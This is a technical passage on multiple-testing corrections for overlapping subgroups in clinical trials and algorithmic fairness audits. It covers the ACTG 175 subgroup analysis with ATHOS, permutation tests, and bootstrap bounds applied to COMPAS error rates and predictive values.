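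The usual analysis of variance treats the number of patients from each subpopulation as fixed. It allows only for chance variation between patients of the same subpopulation on the same treatment, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5. But another trial would recruit a different mix. With 600 patients, we expect 100 from B and 400 from C. If the trial recruits 110 and 390, the average effect among its patients is (4 × 110 − 390)/600, or 0.083, instead of 0. The analysis gives a standard error of 0.041, so the change in the mix has shifted the result by two standard errors. A surplus of ten patients from B is not unusual, because the number recruited from B has a standard deviation of about nine.

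The analysis assumes that each standardised result has a variance of 1. Over repeated trials, the changing mix of patients adds 3.33 to the variance of the result for all patients and 4 to that of the result for B and C together. With a variance of 1, the result for B and C would exceed the shared critical value of about 2.10 in 1.8% of trials, but it exceeds it in 17%. In Luschei and Brannath's simulations, the chance of at least one false confirmation was 18–19%. Larger trials did not help, because the shift caused by the changing mix shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. The same failure affects a trial with a single hypothesis, so the correction for multiple testing does not cause it.

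The treatment did have a positive average effect on those 600 patients. The claim is false only for the population they came from. Benchmark accuracy differs from generalised accuracy in the same way.

An effect of 4 is also very large compared with a standard deviation of 0.5. Yes-or-no outcomes limit the increase in false alarms. Suppose half of the under-25s who repaid are students, and the model in the loan audit flags 5% of the students and 45% of the non-students. The group's false positive rate is then 25%. If that is exactly at the tolerance, an auditor who computes the standard error only from the variation within each half will raise a false alarm 7.2% of the time instead of 5%.

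### How separately fitted models cope

Of the alternatives Luschei and Brannath tried, their "marginal tests" are the closest to multiple marginal models. These tests estimate the variance in each target population from the full spread of its outcomes, including the differences between subpopulations. The score contributions in multiple marginal models also capture that spread, because they use each case's deviation from the mean of the whole group under test. Unlike multiple marginal models, the marginal tests calculate correlations from the group sizes instead of the score contributions.

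The table gives the average familywise error rate over 100 simulated studies of 500 patients each. The permitted rate was 2.5%. The last column is for a bootstrap that redraws the subpopulation sizes along with the outcomes.

| Setting | Group sizes treated as fixed | Marginal tests | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect in any subpopulation | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Effects cancel, moderate differences | 6.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
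| Effects cancel, large differences | 31.5% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Large differences, treatment not balanced within subpopulations | 34.6% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| No effect, but more patients treated in a subpopulation with different outcomes | 61.7% | 39.3% | 2.7% |

The marginal tests are too conservative in the second and third rows because half of each subpopulation received the treatment. The treated and untreated patients therefore had the same mix of subpopulations, and much of the variation in that mix cancelled out of the comparison. But the marginal tests assume that the two mixes vary independently. When untreated outcomes differed greatly between subpopulations, the marginal tests found 6% of the real effects and the bootstrap found 97%.

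In the fourth row, the number of patients in each subpopulation who received the treatment was random. Across all such settings, the marginal tests had error rates between 1.7% and 2.65%, and Luschei and Brannath conclude that no other method controlled the error in all of them. This is encouraging for auditors, because an ordinary sample of loan applicants does not balance students and non-students across the groups being compared.

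No covariance estimate can fix the failure in the last row, because the comparison itself was biased. Two thirds of the patients in one subpopulation received the treatment, compared with half elsewhere, and that subpopulation had different outcomes regardless of treatment. As a result, the marginal tests reported a benefit in 39% of trials of a treatment that had no effect. Comparing effects within each subpopulation before averaging them, with a bootstrap for the critical value, kept the error rate between 2.7% and 3.9%. An audit can have the same problem if it treats a difference in error rates as evidence that the model handles similar people differently, because the groups may contain different mixes of easy and hard cases.

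The fixed-size analysis remains valid for a stronger null hypothesis, that the treatment helps in none of the subpopulations. But rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one subpopulation benefits, without identifying which.

### Two ways to calibrate the maximum in ACTG 175

The HIV trial ACTG 175 raises the same question of which null hypothesis must hold for a test to control false alarms. Wang analyzes 221 overlapping subgroups. Accounting for the overlap lowers the critical value from 3.69, the value at Holm's first step, to 3.48, but this calculation assumes that the correlations between test statistics depend only on the patients the subgroups share. For the actual tests, Wang approximates the distribution of the maximum statistic in two ways.

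The multiplier bootstrap draws one random number per patient from a standard normal distribution and multiplies all of that patient's score contributions by it. It then adds up the results in each subgroup, divides each total by its standard error, and records the largest result. After 10,000 repetitions, the 97.5th percentile of the recorded values is the critical value. Because a patient has the same multiplier in every subgroup, the totals have the same covariances as in multiple marginal models. Given the data, the totals also follow a multivariate normal distribution exactly. The first step of this bootstrap is therefore essentially the normal version of multiple marginal models, done by simulation, so where the bootstrap fails, the normal version may fail too.

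Re-randomisation keeps each patient's outcome fixed and reassigns the treatments at random, following the trial's own assignment rules. After each reassignment, it recomputes every subgroup's result and records the largest. If the treatment changes nobody's outcome, the real assignment is one more draw from the same random process, so its largest result has at most a 2.5% chance of being among the top 2.5%. This holds for any number of patients.

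| | Multiplier bootstrap | Re-randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis it protects | The average effect is zero or negative | The treatment changes no outcome in the subgroup |
| Guarantee | Approximate, for large subgroups | Exact at any size |

If a treatment changes outcomes without any average benefit, for instance by helping half the patients and harming the rest, re-randomisation may use the wrong correlations. In a difference between two averages, the smaller treatment arm contributes more uncertainty per patient. Redrawing the assignments mixes the outcomes of both arms, so the larger arm supplies most of the values and has too much influence. Studentising, which means dividing each result by its standard error, corrects the variances but not the correlations.

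Wang gives an example with ten subgroups that share a common core of patients. Each subgroup also has an equal number of patients who belong to no other subgroup. Two thirds of the patients receive the treatment, which has no average effect but raises the standard deviation of outcomes from 0.5 to 2 in the core and lowers it from 2 to 0.5 among the other patients. The correlation between two subgroups is the share of their variance that comes from the core. The correct weight for each arm's variance is one divided by that arm's share of patients, which is 1.5 for the treated arm and 3 for the control arm. The core then contributes 1.5 × 4 + 3 × 0.25 = 6.75 out of a total of 19.125, which gives a correlation of 0.35. Re-randomisation swaps the weights and gives 0.65. Because this correlation is too high, the critical value is too low and the error rate is 3.5% instead of 2.5%. With 50 subgroups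 and three quarters of the patients treated, the error rate reaches 6.4%.

Wang's procedure, ATHOS, confirms a subgroup only if both methods reject its null hypothesis. A false confirmation requires both to be wrong, so each method's guarantee also holds for ATHOS under that method's conditions. Both methods work step by step, as Holm's does, and lower the critical value after each rejection. When the two arms are equally large, the two methods' critical values converge as the trial grows, so requiring both rejections loses almost no power.

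### The confirmed subgroups

Wang compares the change in CD4 count over about 20 weeks between patients on zidovudine alone and patients who also took a second drug. Every subgroup has at least 50 members.

| Method | Confirmed with didanosine added (of 221) | Confirmed with zalcitabine added (of 223) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 212 | 170 |
| Holm | 179 | 62 |
| One shared critical value | 172 | 68 |
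| Re-randomisation, step by step | 188 | 73 |
| Multiplier bootstrap, step by step | 195 | 77 |
| ATHOS | 188 | 73 |

Accounting for correlations helped less than the gap between 3.69 and 3.48 suggests, because didanosine's effect was large enough that 162 subgroups had results above 3.69 anyway. The drug raised the CD4 count by 72 cells per cubic millimetre, with a standard error of 8. Using one critical value for all subgroups, which gives simultaneous confidence intervals, confirmed fewer subgroups than Holm's procedure for didanosine but more for zalcitabine, whose effect was half as large. An auditor's choice between simultaneous intervals and a stepwise procedure can therefore matter as much as the choice to use correlations. The exact counts also depend on the random draws. With ten other seeds, ATHOS confirmed 187 to 195 subgroups for didanosine and 68 to 76 for zalcitabine.

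The 33 subgroups that ATHOS did not confirm for didanosine all had estimated gains of at least 30 cells, but the subgroups were small, with a median of 95 members, so the trial had little power to confirm them. In the zalcitabine comparison, ATHOS confirmed a benefit for patients under 40 (a gain of 41 cells) but not for older patients (22 cells). This doesn't show that the drug works better in younger patients, because the difference between the two effects had a p-value of 0.17. Likewise, an audit that raises an alarm for women and not for men hasn't shown that the model treats women worse than men. That is a separate hypothesis, which the auditor must include in the family in order to report it.

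Wang also gives a way to judge in advance whether a long list of subgroups is worth testing. If the treatment works equally well for everyone, the result for a subgroup with a quarter of the patients is about half as many standard errors from zero as the overall result. For that subgroup to pass a critical value of 3.5, the overall result must be about 7 standard errors from zero. In JOBS II, a trial of a workshop for job seekers, the overall effect on depression was 2.1 standard errors from zero. Without adjustment, 26 of 129 subgroups showed a benefit, but no familywise procedure confirmed any of them.

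### Why the smallest cell matters

Wang simulated trials of a treatment that does nothing, with yes-or-no outcomes and twice as many patients on the treatment as on the control. The permitted error rate was again 2.5%.

| Patients | Subgroups | Multiplier bootstrap | Holm, t-tests | Holm, exact tests | ATHOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,497 | 40.5% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 1,537 | 25.4% | 13.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
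| 1,000 | 1,537 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 1,537 | 6.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Holm's procedure requires no assumption about correlations, but it failed too when its p-values came from t-tests, so the trouble must lie largely in the individual tests. Wang's rules allowed subgroups with as few as 20 patients and five in an arm. Suppose a subgroup has 14 treated patients and 6 controls, and 8 of the treated patients recover but none of the controls do. Since the six control outcomes are identical, their estimated variance is zero. The difference of 57 percentage points is then 4.3 estimated standard errors, which the normal distribution would produce by chance about once in 130,000 trials. But if the treatment does nothing and 8 of the 20 patients were going to recover anyway, the chance that all eight are in the treated arm is 2.4%. With 1,500 subgroups, some are likely to show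 such a pattern. Wang sets a minimum for the variance, but the difference is still 3.6 standard errors.

The exact tests in the table compute this kind of probability directly, by counting the ways the recoveries could fall between the two arms. In the simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, Holm's procedure with exact p-values never had an error rate above 1.6%. The exact tests also protect against false claims about average effects, because two groups with the same rate of a yes-or-no outcome have the same distribution. ATHOS doesn't guarantee this protection in small samples. In a version of the shared-core example with 500 patients and about 23 controls per subgroup, its error rate was 4.1%, compared with 1.1% for the exact tests. However, the exact tests have less power. In simulations with 2,000 patients and real effects, they made 22% to 51% fewer correct confirmations than ATHOS.

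Rare outcomes can instead make the adjustment too strict. If only three of the 20 patients recover, all on the treatment, the result is 2 standard errors from zero and can't reach a critical value meant for 1,500 tests. In the simulation with 200 patients, rare events and equal arms, the bootstrap produced false claims in only 0.5% of trials. An audit of rare errors in small groups may therefore be unable to find anything, and the absence of alarms would be little evidence that the model works well.

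Wang proves a bound on the bootstrap's excess error that depends on the expected size of the smallest subgroup, not the size of the trial. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so adding a thousand large subgroups increases it less than adding a few tiny ones. However, it doesn't give a practical minimum subgroup size. For 200 patients and 1,497 subgroups, its conditions would require the smallest subgroup to have about 50 million patients.

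In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for choosing which test to use in an audit. They compare the rate of favourable decisions in a group with the rate among everyone else, which gives four cells of favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. They use the normal distribution only if every cell contains at least 30 cases. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test with a flat prior over the four cell probabilities. The test draws many sets of probabilities that are plausible given the counts, and flags the group if the central 95% of the resulting differences in rates excludes zero. Even large groups may fail the 30-case rule when the audited metric is an error rate. If the false positive rate is 1%, for example, a group needs 3,000 people without the outcome to give 30 expected false positives.

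Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small to show any disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% of the whole population, a group needs at least 35 members to show one, even if the model rejects all of them. The probability that all 35 would be rejected by chance is about 2.5% (0.9³⁵), and in smaller groups it is too high to rule out chance. Their algorithm tests one group at a time, so an auditor still has to correct for the number of groups. With Bonferroni's correction for 100 groups, the minimum rises to about 79 members.

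An auditor with both large and small groups could split the permitted error rate between two methods, for example by using multiple marginal models at 4% for the large groups and Holm's procedure with exact tests at 1% for the small ones. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance of any false alarm would be at most about 5%. The auditor should assign groups to the two methods before seeing the results, based on group size and the expected number of errors.

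### What shuffling group labels tests

Re-randomisation is exact in a trial because the treatments were assigned at random. An auditor can also shuffle the labels "men" and "women" and recompute the disparity, but people were not randomly assigned to these groups. Shuffling the labels is therefore exact only if the two groups have the same distribution of everything that enters the test.

In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) point out that the hypothesis checked by a shuffle test is much stronger than equal performance. If men and women differ in income or in how often they repay loans, the test may reject for that reason alone. They also warn that some open-source fairness packages include permutation tests that are not valid for their stated purpose.

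For example, suppose an audit compares a model's false positive rates for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 800 men and 200 women repaid their loans, and the model has the same false positive rate for both groups. The variance of the observed difference is proportional to 1/800 + 1/200, or 0.00625. After shuffling, each group has about 500 people who repaid, so the variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/500, or 0.004. The standard deviation of the shuffled differences is therefore too small by a factor of 1.25, and a test meant to have a 5% error rate raises a false alarm 9.4% of the time.

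DiCiccio and colleagues recommend studentising the difference, with the standard error recalculated after every shuffle. This makes the test approximately valid for the metric itself in large samples. They also consider shuffling separately among people with and without the outcome, which removes the problem of different repayment rates. For a single false positive rate, this test is exact because it compares two proportions, and equal proportions mean equal distributions.

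Neither remedy is enough for a whole family of tests. If an auditor compares men with women in many overlapping subgroups and shuffles the labels to calibrate the maximum test statistic, Wang's problem with the correlations returns whenever the two groups differ in size. Audits of a small minority are especially vulnerable because the groups being compared differ greatly in size.

### A weaker target: the population-wise error rate

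Where groups overlap, some statisticians propose limiting the population-wise error rate instead of the familywise error rate. *A Prediction Interval for the Population-Wise Error Rate* (Luschei and Brannath, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly selected patient will receive an ineffective treatment. A patient who belongs to only one of the tested groups can be affected only by a false claim about that group, so the familywise rate overstates that patient's risk.

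With two overlapping groups, the new rate averages three risks, each weighted by the number of people who face it. People in only one group face the risk of a false claim about that group, and people in both face the risk of a false claim about either. *Multiple Type I Error Concepts for Clinical Trials with Overlapping Populations* (Luschei and Brannath, 2026) works through a case in which a third of the people are in only the first group, a third are in only the second, and a third are in both. With a permitted error of 2.5%, the critical value for the new rate is 2.06, compared with 1.96 for no adjustment and 2.21 for the familywise rate.

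The average risk across all patients can be low even when some patients face a high risk. If the trial adds a third, separate group with 75% of all patients, the critical value drops to 1.99, and the average risk in the first group rises from 2.8% to 3.3% although that group has not changed. Luschei and Brannath therefore propose a stricter version that limits the average risk within every tested group. In their simulations with two to five groups, the patients at greatest risk faced an average error rate of 3.8–4.9% under the original version and 3.0–3.7% under the stricter one. For nested groups, the stricter version is identical to the familywise rate.

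The population-wise rate suits an audit that certifies groups as adequately served, because the people in a wrongly certified group bear the harm. It suits accusations poorly, because one wrong finding can discredit the audit, but a false alarm about a group that makes up 1% of the population would barely raise the average. Luschei and Brannath note that effects with opposite signs can cancel and invalidate the usual critical values for this weaker target too, and they again replace those values using a bootstrap.

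## The COMPAS risk score: bounding error rates for every overlapping group

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, uses answers to 137 questions about the defendant to calculate a score from 1 to 10, but does not publish the calculation. US courts use such scores in decisions about who can go free, including how high to set a bond. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants did in the two years after they were scored, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

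ProPublica emphasised the false positive rate (among people who did not reoffend, the share with high scores), while Northpointe emphasised the positive predictive value, also called precision (among people with high scores, the share who reoffended). The table uses counts from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), where a high score is 5 or more.

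| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| High score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score, yet a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both can be true because the groups reoffended at different rates (51% and 39%). For any group,

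false positive rate = true positive rate × (reoffenders / non-reoffenders) × (1 − PPV) / PPV,

where PPV is the positive predictive value. Even if COMPAS had the same true positive rate and the same PPV for both groups, its false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Which metric an audit should use is therefore a question about fairness that statistics can't settle. An auditor can, however, test both metrics in many groups and limit the false alarms across the whole table.

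### Both metrics as marginal models

Each metric is an average over some of the defendants, so its marginal model has one mean and no predictors. The model for the false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, and the model for PPV uses only people with high risk scores. A person's score contribution is the difference between their result (0 or 1) and the mean, divided by the number of people in the model.

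Suppose a group has 1,000 people, half of whom reoffend, with a false positive rate of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 0.6. Then 150 non-reoffenders and 300 reoffenders have high scores, and the PPV is 300/450, or 0.667. These are the contributions in percentage points:

| Person | Number | To the false positive rate | To the PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, did not reoffend | 150 | +0.140 | −0.148 |
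| Low score, did not reoffend | 350 | −0.060 | 0 |
| High score, reoffended | 300 | 0 | +0.074 |
| Low score, reoffended | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Only the 150 false positives contribute to both estimates, and each of them raises one and lowers the other. The covariance is 150 × 0.140 × (−0.148), or −3.11. The standard errors are 2.05 and 2.22 points, so the correlation is −3.11 / (2.05 × 2.22), or about −0.68. For these two metrics the general formula simplifies to

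correlation = −√((1 − false positive rate) × PPV).

The sign of the correlation between the test statistics matters for one-sided tests. An auditor looking for harm would test whether the false positive rate is too high and whether the PPV is too low. An extra false positive pushes both tests towards an alarm, so their statistics are positively correlated (+0.68). The shared critical value is then about 1.88, compared with 1.96 for Bonferroni. If the auditor instead tested whether each metric is too high, the two false alarms would almost never occur together, and Bonferroni's value would be practically exact.

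No one counts toward both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, so the estimated covariance of the two is zero, and in large samples the estimates are independent. When Cherian and Candès audit both rates, they allow half the permitted error for each, and point out that independence makes this split only slightly stricter than necessary. With 2.5% for each rate, the chance of a false alarm in at least one is 4.94%, just under the permitted 5%.

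We can apply the full method to the racial gaps in the first table. The gap in PPV has a correlation of −0.62 with the gap in false positive rates and −0.41 with the gap in false negative rates.

| Gap (Black minus white) | Estimate | Standard error | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | +21.4 points | 1.6 | 17.6 to 25.2 |
| False negative rate | −19.7 points | 1.9 | −24.2 to −15.2 |
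| Positive predictive value | +3.8 points | 2.0 | −0.8 to 8.5 |

The gaps in the two error rates are far from zero, while the data are compatible with equal predictive values. The critical value is 2.36, compared with 2.39 for Bonferroni, so accounting for the correlations hardly narrows the intervals. It would help more in a table of many overlapping groups.

None of the published COMPAS audits described below uses multiple marginal models, and the method isn't established practice in AI auditing. The case for using it is mathematical. The defendants are separate cases, each metric is a smooth function of averages, and large samples make the estimates approximately normal.

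### Cherian and Candès's bootstrap

The closest published method is the one by Cherian and Candès, who audit COMPAS for groups defined by race, sex and age together. They define a group's disparity as

ε(G) = average of the metric in group G − target.

The target can be a fixed number or an estimate, such as the average over everyone or the rate in a reference group. The auditor wants a lower bound on every group's disparity such that all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability.

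They use the bootstrap to find out how far the estimates might be off. They draw *n* cases from the audit data with replacement, recompute the target and every group's disparity, and record how much each disparity has moved. Repeating this 500 times shows how large the biggest error in the family tends to be. The bootstrap draws whole cases, so a person who belongs to five groups enters or leaves all five together. This reproduces the correlations between groups without estimating them separately.

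The largest raw error across groups nearly always comes from a tiny group, whose average can jump by 50 points when one person drops out. The distribution of this maximum is hard to estimate, and using it would subtract the same large margin from every group's estimate, even for groups with thousands of members. Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each error by roughly the square of the group's share of the data before taking the maximum. This makes the distribution easier to estimate, but they must then divide by the same factor to get the bounds, which makes them extremely wide for small groups. A group with a tenth of the data gets a margin 100 times as wide as the whole population's, although its standard error is only about three times as large.

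Their remedy is to rescale the errors before taking the maximum. The scaling factor is

s(G) = max(share of G, 1%)^(3/2) × a standard deviation,

which makes the margin proportional to 1/√(group size) for any group with at least 1% of the data. For smaller groups the margin grows much faster. A group with 0.25% of the data gets one eight times as wide as its size alone would require, which protects the audit from the groups where the normal approximation is worst.

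The standard deviation in the formula is a weighted average of the group's own and the whole population's. With the setting Cherian and Candès recommend, the group's own standard deviation gets only 9% of the weight if the group has a tenth of the data. They chose this setting because estimating each group's variance made the bounds less reliable in small samples. Their 2023 preprint recommended ignoring the group's own variance altogether. The bounds remain jointly valid, but a group whose outcomes vary little gets a wider margin than it needs. If 5% of its non-reoffenders have high scores, compared with 32% overall, the margin is about twice as wide as it would be using only the group's own standard deviation.

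This table compares the procedure with multiple marginal models:

| Step | Multiple marginal models | Cherian and Candès |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | One fitted model per comparison | Group average minus target |
| Correlations | Sums of products of score contributions | Redrawing whole cases |
| Standardisation | Each estimate's own standard error | Group size, with a floor at 1%, and a blended standard deviation |
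| Critical value | Maximum of correlated normal or t variables | 95th percentile of 500 bootstrap maxima |
| Several metrics | One family, including correlations between metrics | One audit per metric, sharing the permitted error |
| Number of groups | A finite list | A finite list in practice, some infinite collections in theory |

Both methods are based on score contributions. To derive the variance of a disparity, Cherian and Candès write the error as a sum of these contributions, one per case. Each is the case's deviation from the group mean divided by the group size, minus the case's effect on the target. If the denominator were each group's own standard error, with no floor, the two methods would give almost the same bounds for large groups.

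That expression also shows how the target affects precision. If the target is the average over everyone, members of the group contribute to both sides of the subtraction, and part of their effect cancels. When outcomes vary equally in every group, this reduces the variance of the disparity, compared with a fixed target, by the group's share of the data. The standard error for a group with 36% of the defendants is then 20% smaller. If the target comes from a separate reference group, the variances of the two groups' averages add.

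### Infinitely many groups

An auditor may not want to choose age brackets in advance, but there are infinitely many possible age ranges, and Bonferroni's correction can't handle infinitely many groups. Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, their bounds still hold for every group at once if the metric is bounded and the collection of groups has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

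The VC dimension measures how freely a collection of groups can separate people. It is the size of the largest possible set of people in which every subset can be picked out by some group in the collection. Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2. For two people of different ages, there are ranges that include neither, only the younger, only the older, and both. With three people of different ages, any range that includes the youngest and the oldest also includes the one in between. Rectangles on a graph of age against income, each combining an age range with an income range, have a VC dimension of 4.

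A finite dimension limits how many distinct groups an auditor can search in a given sample. Among 1,000 people, all of different ages, age ranges can pick out only about 500,000 of the 2^1,000 possible subsets. Most of those ranges overlap almost completely with others, so their errors are nearly the same. Without such a limit, an auditor could define a group as exactly the people the model got wrong, and that group's error rate would be 100% for any imperfect model.

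The bounds are hard to compute for most infinite collections of groups, because each bootstrap repetition has to search for the group with the largest error. Cherian and Candès say that auditors who want confidence bounds must realistically use a finite list. Efficient algorithms exist for intervals and rectangles, but they only give a yes-or-no certificate that a group meets a threshold.

A fine grid often does almost as well. In one example, Cherian and Candès test a method that produces prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time on average. They divide the range of the input variable, from 0 to 5, into steps of 0.1 and audit all 1,275 sub-ranges that start and end on the grid. With 95% confidence, the intervals contain the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every sub-range of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every sub-range of length 2. An audit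 of this size with 1,600 cases takes less than seven seconds on a laptop.

They also go beyond groups by letting people count partly, with weights that vary smoothly with their characteristics. Finding the worst case over all such weightings means computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which takes about a second and a half. These weightings can approximate a group that nobody listed. For one such group, a union of three separate sub-ranges, the lower bound on coverage was 84.0% at 90% confidence.

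### Coverage and error rates in simulations

The guarantees hold in large samples, so an auditor needs to know how many cases are enough. Cherian and Candès ran 200 simulated audits at each sample size. All the bounds should hold simultaneously in 90% of audits, and at most 10% of audits should produce a false certificate.

| | 100 cases | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bounds hold: linear model, unscaled | 84% | 83% | 86% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
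| All bounds hold: linear model, rescaled | 84% | 81% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 88% |
| All bounds hold: prediction intervals, rescaled | 81.5% | 87% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 91% |
| Any false certificate: linear model, groups at the threshold | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Any false certificate: prediction intervals | 8.1% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

With 200 cases, the rescaled bounds failed in 19% of audits instead of 10%, so Cherian and Candès's description of the gap between promised and actual coverage as minimal even in small samples seems generous. Coverage is close to the target from about 800 cases. Each setting was tested with 200 audits, so a coverage estimate near 90% can easily be off by two points.

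Rescaling the bounds let them confirm many more sub-ranges. In the linear model with 400 cases, the unscaled bounds confirmed 15% of the sub-ranges whose error was truly below a threshold of 0.5, and the rescaled bounds confirmed 43%. Some claims remain hard to confirm with samples of this size. Even with 1,600 cases, the yes-or-no certificates confirmed only 6% of the sub-ranges where the prediction intervals truly met their 90% target.

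Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, independently tested the unscaled bootstrap with 2,000 to 8,000 cases and up to ten groups that did not overlap. It covered all the true disparities in 89–93% of simulations instead of the intended 95%. The theorem predicts that this shortfall should vanish as the sample grows, but more data did not help. The cause may be how they turned a one-sided procedure into a two-sided region, since using one-sided 95% limits on both sides would fail about 10% of the time. Their own method reached 94–95%, but it produces a joint region like the ellipsoids discussed earlier, so an auditor can't tell from it which group is affected.

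### What the bootstrap audit found in COMPAS

Northpointe argued that high scores were no less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones. Cherian and Candès tested this on 2,525 Black and white defendants with high scores. With 90% confidence, the positive predictive value was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. This is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple testing.

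They then computed simultaneous 90% intervals for 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, with white defendants as the reference. The intervals supported Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value for several Black subgroups but not all. Younger men tended to have a higher predictive value than the white reference group.

To flag harm, they compared each group with the average defendant, with a tolerance of 5 points. They controlled the false discovery rate at 10% using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

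| Metric | Flagged groups |
|---|---|
| False positive rate more than 5 points above average | Younger Black defendants and nearly every group of under-25s |
| Positive predictive value more than 5 points below average | Women, women under 25 and white women under 25 |

The audit therefore adds age to a dispute that had been about race. It also shows that predictive value can be equal for Black and white defendants but still differ among other groups, since a high score overstated the risk for young white women more than for the average defendant.

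The paper's main text gives 48 as the number of groups in the family of false positive rates, but the caption of the figure showing the same results gives 58, which is also the number in the audit of predictive values. The 58 may have been copied from that audit, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The difference is small in practice, since the strictest threshold in Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would be 0.0021 with 48 groups and 0.0017 with 58. But to check the guarantee, a reader needs the exact list of groups, including any rule for leaving out small ones.

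The data also contain an error that correcting for multiple testing cannot fix. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year reoffending rate in the file is 45.1% but should be 36.2%, because ProPublica did not apply the same cut-off date to reoffenders as to everyone else. False positive and false negative rates barely change, because each is computed only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. Predictive values are computed across both groups, so they are too high. If the surplus reoffenders were spread evenly, removing them would lower the overall predictive value from 61% to about 52%. The gap between Black and white defendants would then stay near 4 points, but an uneven spread could change it.

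### Which error to control when certifying and when flagging

Cherian and Candès control the familywise error rate when certifying groups and the less strict false discovery rate when flagging them, because a false certificate could expose people to a harmful model. They also expect most groups to be within the tolerance, so they want to measure false flags as a share of all flags rather than of all groups tested.

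The proof for flagging assumes a known target and either groups that don't overlap or a yes-or-no metric. With a yes-or-no metric, overlap creates a kind of positive dependence between the p-values under which Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure remains valid. Nearly all the error rates in a classification audit are yes-or-no metrics, but an average estimated from the same data is not a known target. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work anyway and tested it on models that predicted people's incomes from US census data, auditing 89 groups by age, race and sex. The share of false flags never exceeded 4.5%, even in settings that break the assumptions, and the limit was 10%. The rates were low because few groups had a disparity exactly at the threshold.

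Overlapping groups create a different problem for the false discovery rate because they make discoveries hard to count. The three flags for low predictive value are nested, so all may come from the same young white women. Such duplicates also loosen the standard for other groups. In a family of 48 groups with a 10% limit, the only flagged group needs a p-value of at most 0.0021. If 20 overlapping groups already have smaller p-values because they contain the same badly served people, an unrelated group needs a p-value of at most 0.044. The expected share of flags that are false stays within 10%, but the evidence behind an individual flag can be weak. Controlling the familywise error rate avoids this weakness, because adding duplicates of a true violation does not push the chance of a false alarm elsewhere above the limit.

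A more basic objection is that flags can have very different consequences. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues distinguish formal declarations of a violation from early screening. In a formal declaration, a false flag is the more serious error, which contradicts the assumption behind controlling only the false discovery rate. Cherian and Candès's argument therefore applies to screening but not to formal declarations.

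The three papers use "certify" for three different claims, which can hide this difference. Cherian and Candès certify a group as safe when the data rule out an unacceptable disparity. In their paper on tolerances, Tang and colleagues certify a violation when the data rule out an acceptable disparity. In their earlier paper, they issue a certificate of fairness whenever the test fails to find a disparity. That certificate is the easiest to get with a small sample, because a test with little data seldom finds a disparity, so it gives little protection to the people in a group.

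### Testing against a tolerance

Tang and colleagues use empirical likelihood to test for violations. Their test measures how much the data would have to be reweighted to make the disparity acceptable. Every case starts with the same weight, and the method changes the weights as little as possible until the weighted disparity equals the tolerance. If the estimated disparity is already within the tolerance, the weights don't change and the measure is zero.

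For a yes-or-no metric, this is the ordinary likelihood ratio test for a proportion. In the loan audit, the model flagged 100 of the 400 under-25s who repaid, and the acceptable limit was 20% (an average of 15% plus a tolerance of 5 points). The cost is

−2 × [100 × ln(0.20/0.25) + 300 × ln(0.80/0.75)] = 5.91.

At a 5% error rate, the threshold is 2.71, which is 1.645 squared. The p-value is 0.0075, compared with 0.010 from the simpler calculation with a standard error. This test's advantage is larger for skewed measurements in small groups. In simulations where all 26 groups, of about 38 people each, violated the tolerance by 0.10, this test found 60% of the violations and the t-test found 28%.

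To audit many groups, Tang and colleagues apply Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to the p-values. They prove that this controls the share of false flags only when the groups don't overlap and the reference value is known in advance, so the proof doesn't cover an audit of both women and women under 25. Controlling the share of false flags is also an odd fit for their aim, because a 5% limit still allows, on average, one false flag among 20. An auditor who needs to avoid any false flag could instead apply Holm's procedure to the same p-values, which controls the familywise error rate even when groups overlap.

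The screening tests are designed to allow more false alerts. The method splits a group into two halves and pairs members across them. The differences within pairs average zero regardless of the group's disparity, and the sums average twice the disparity. The test always includes a statistic based on the differences. It adds one based on the sums only when the sums exceed the tolerance by enough to pass a preliminary test at the 8% level. In the more sensitive version, passing this preliminary test practically guarantees an alert in large samples.

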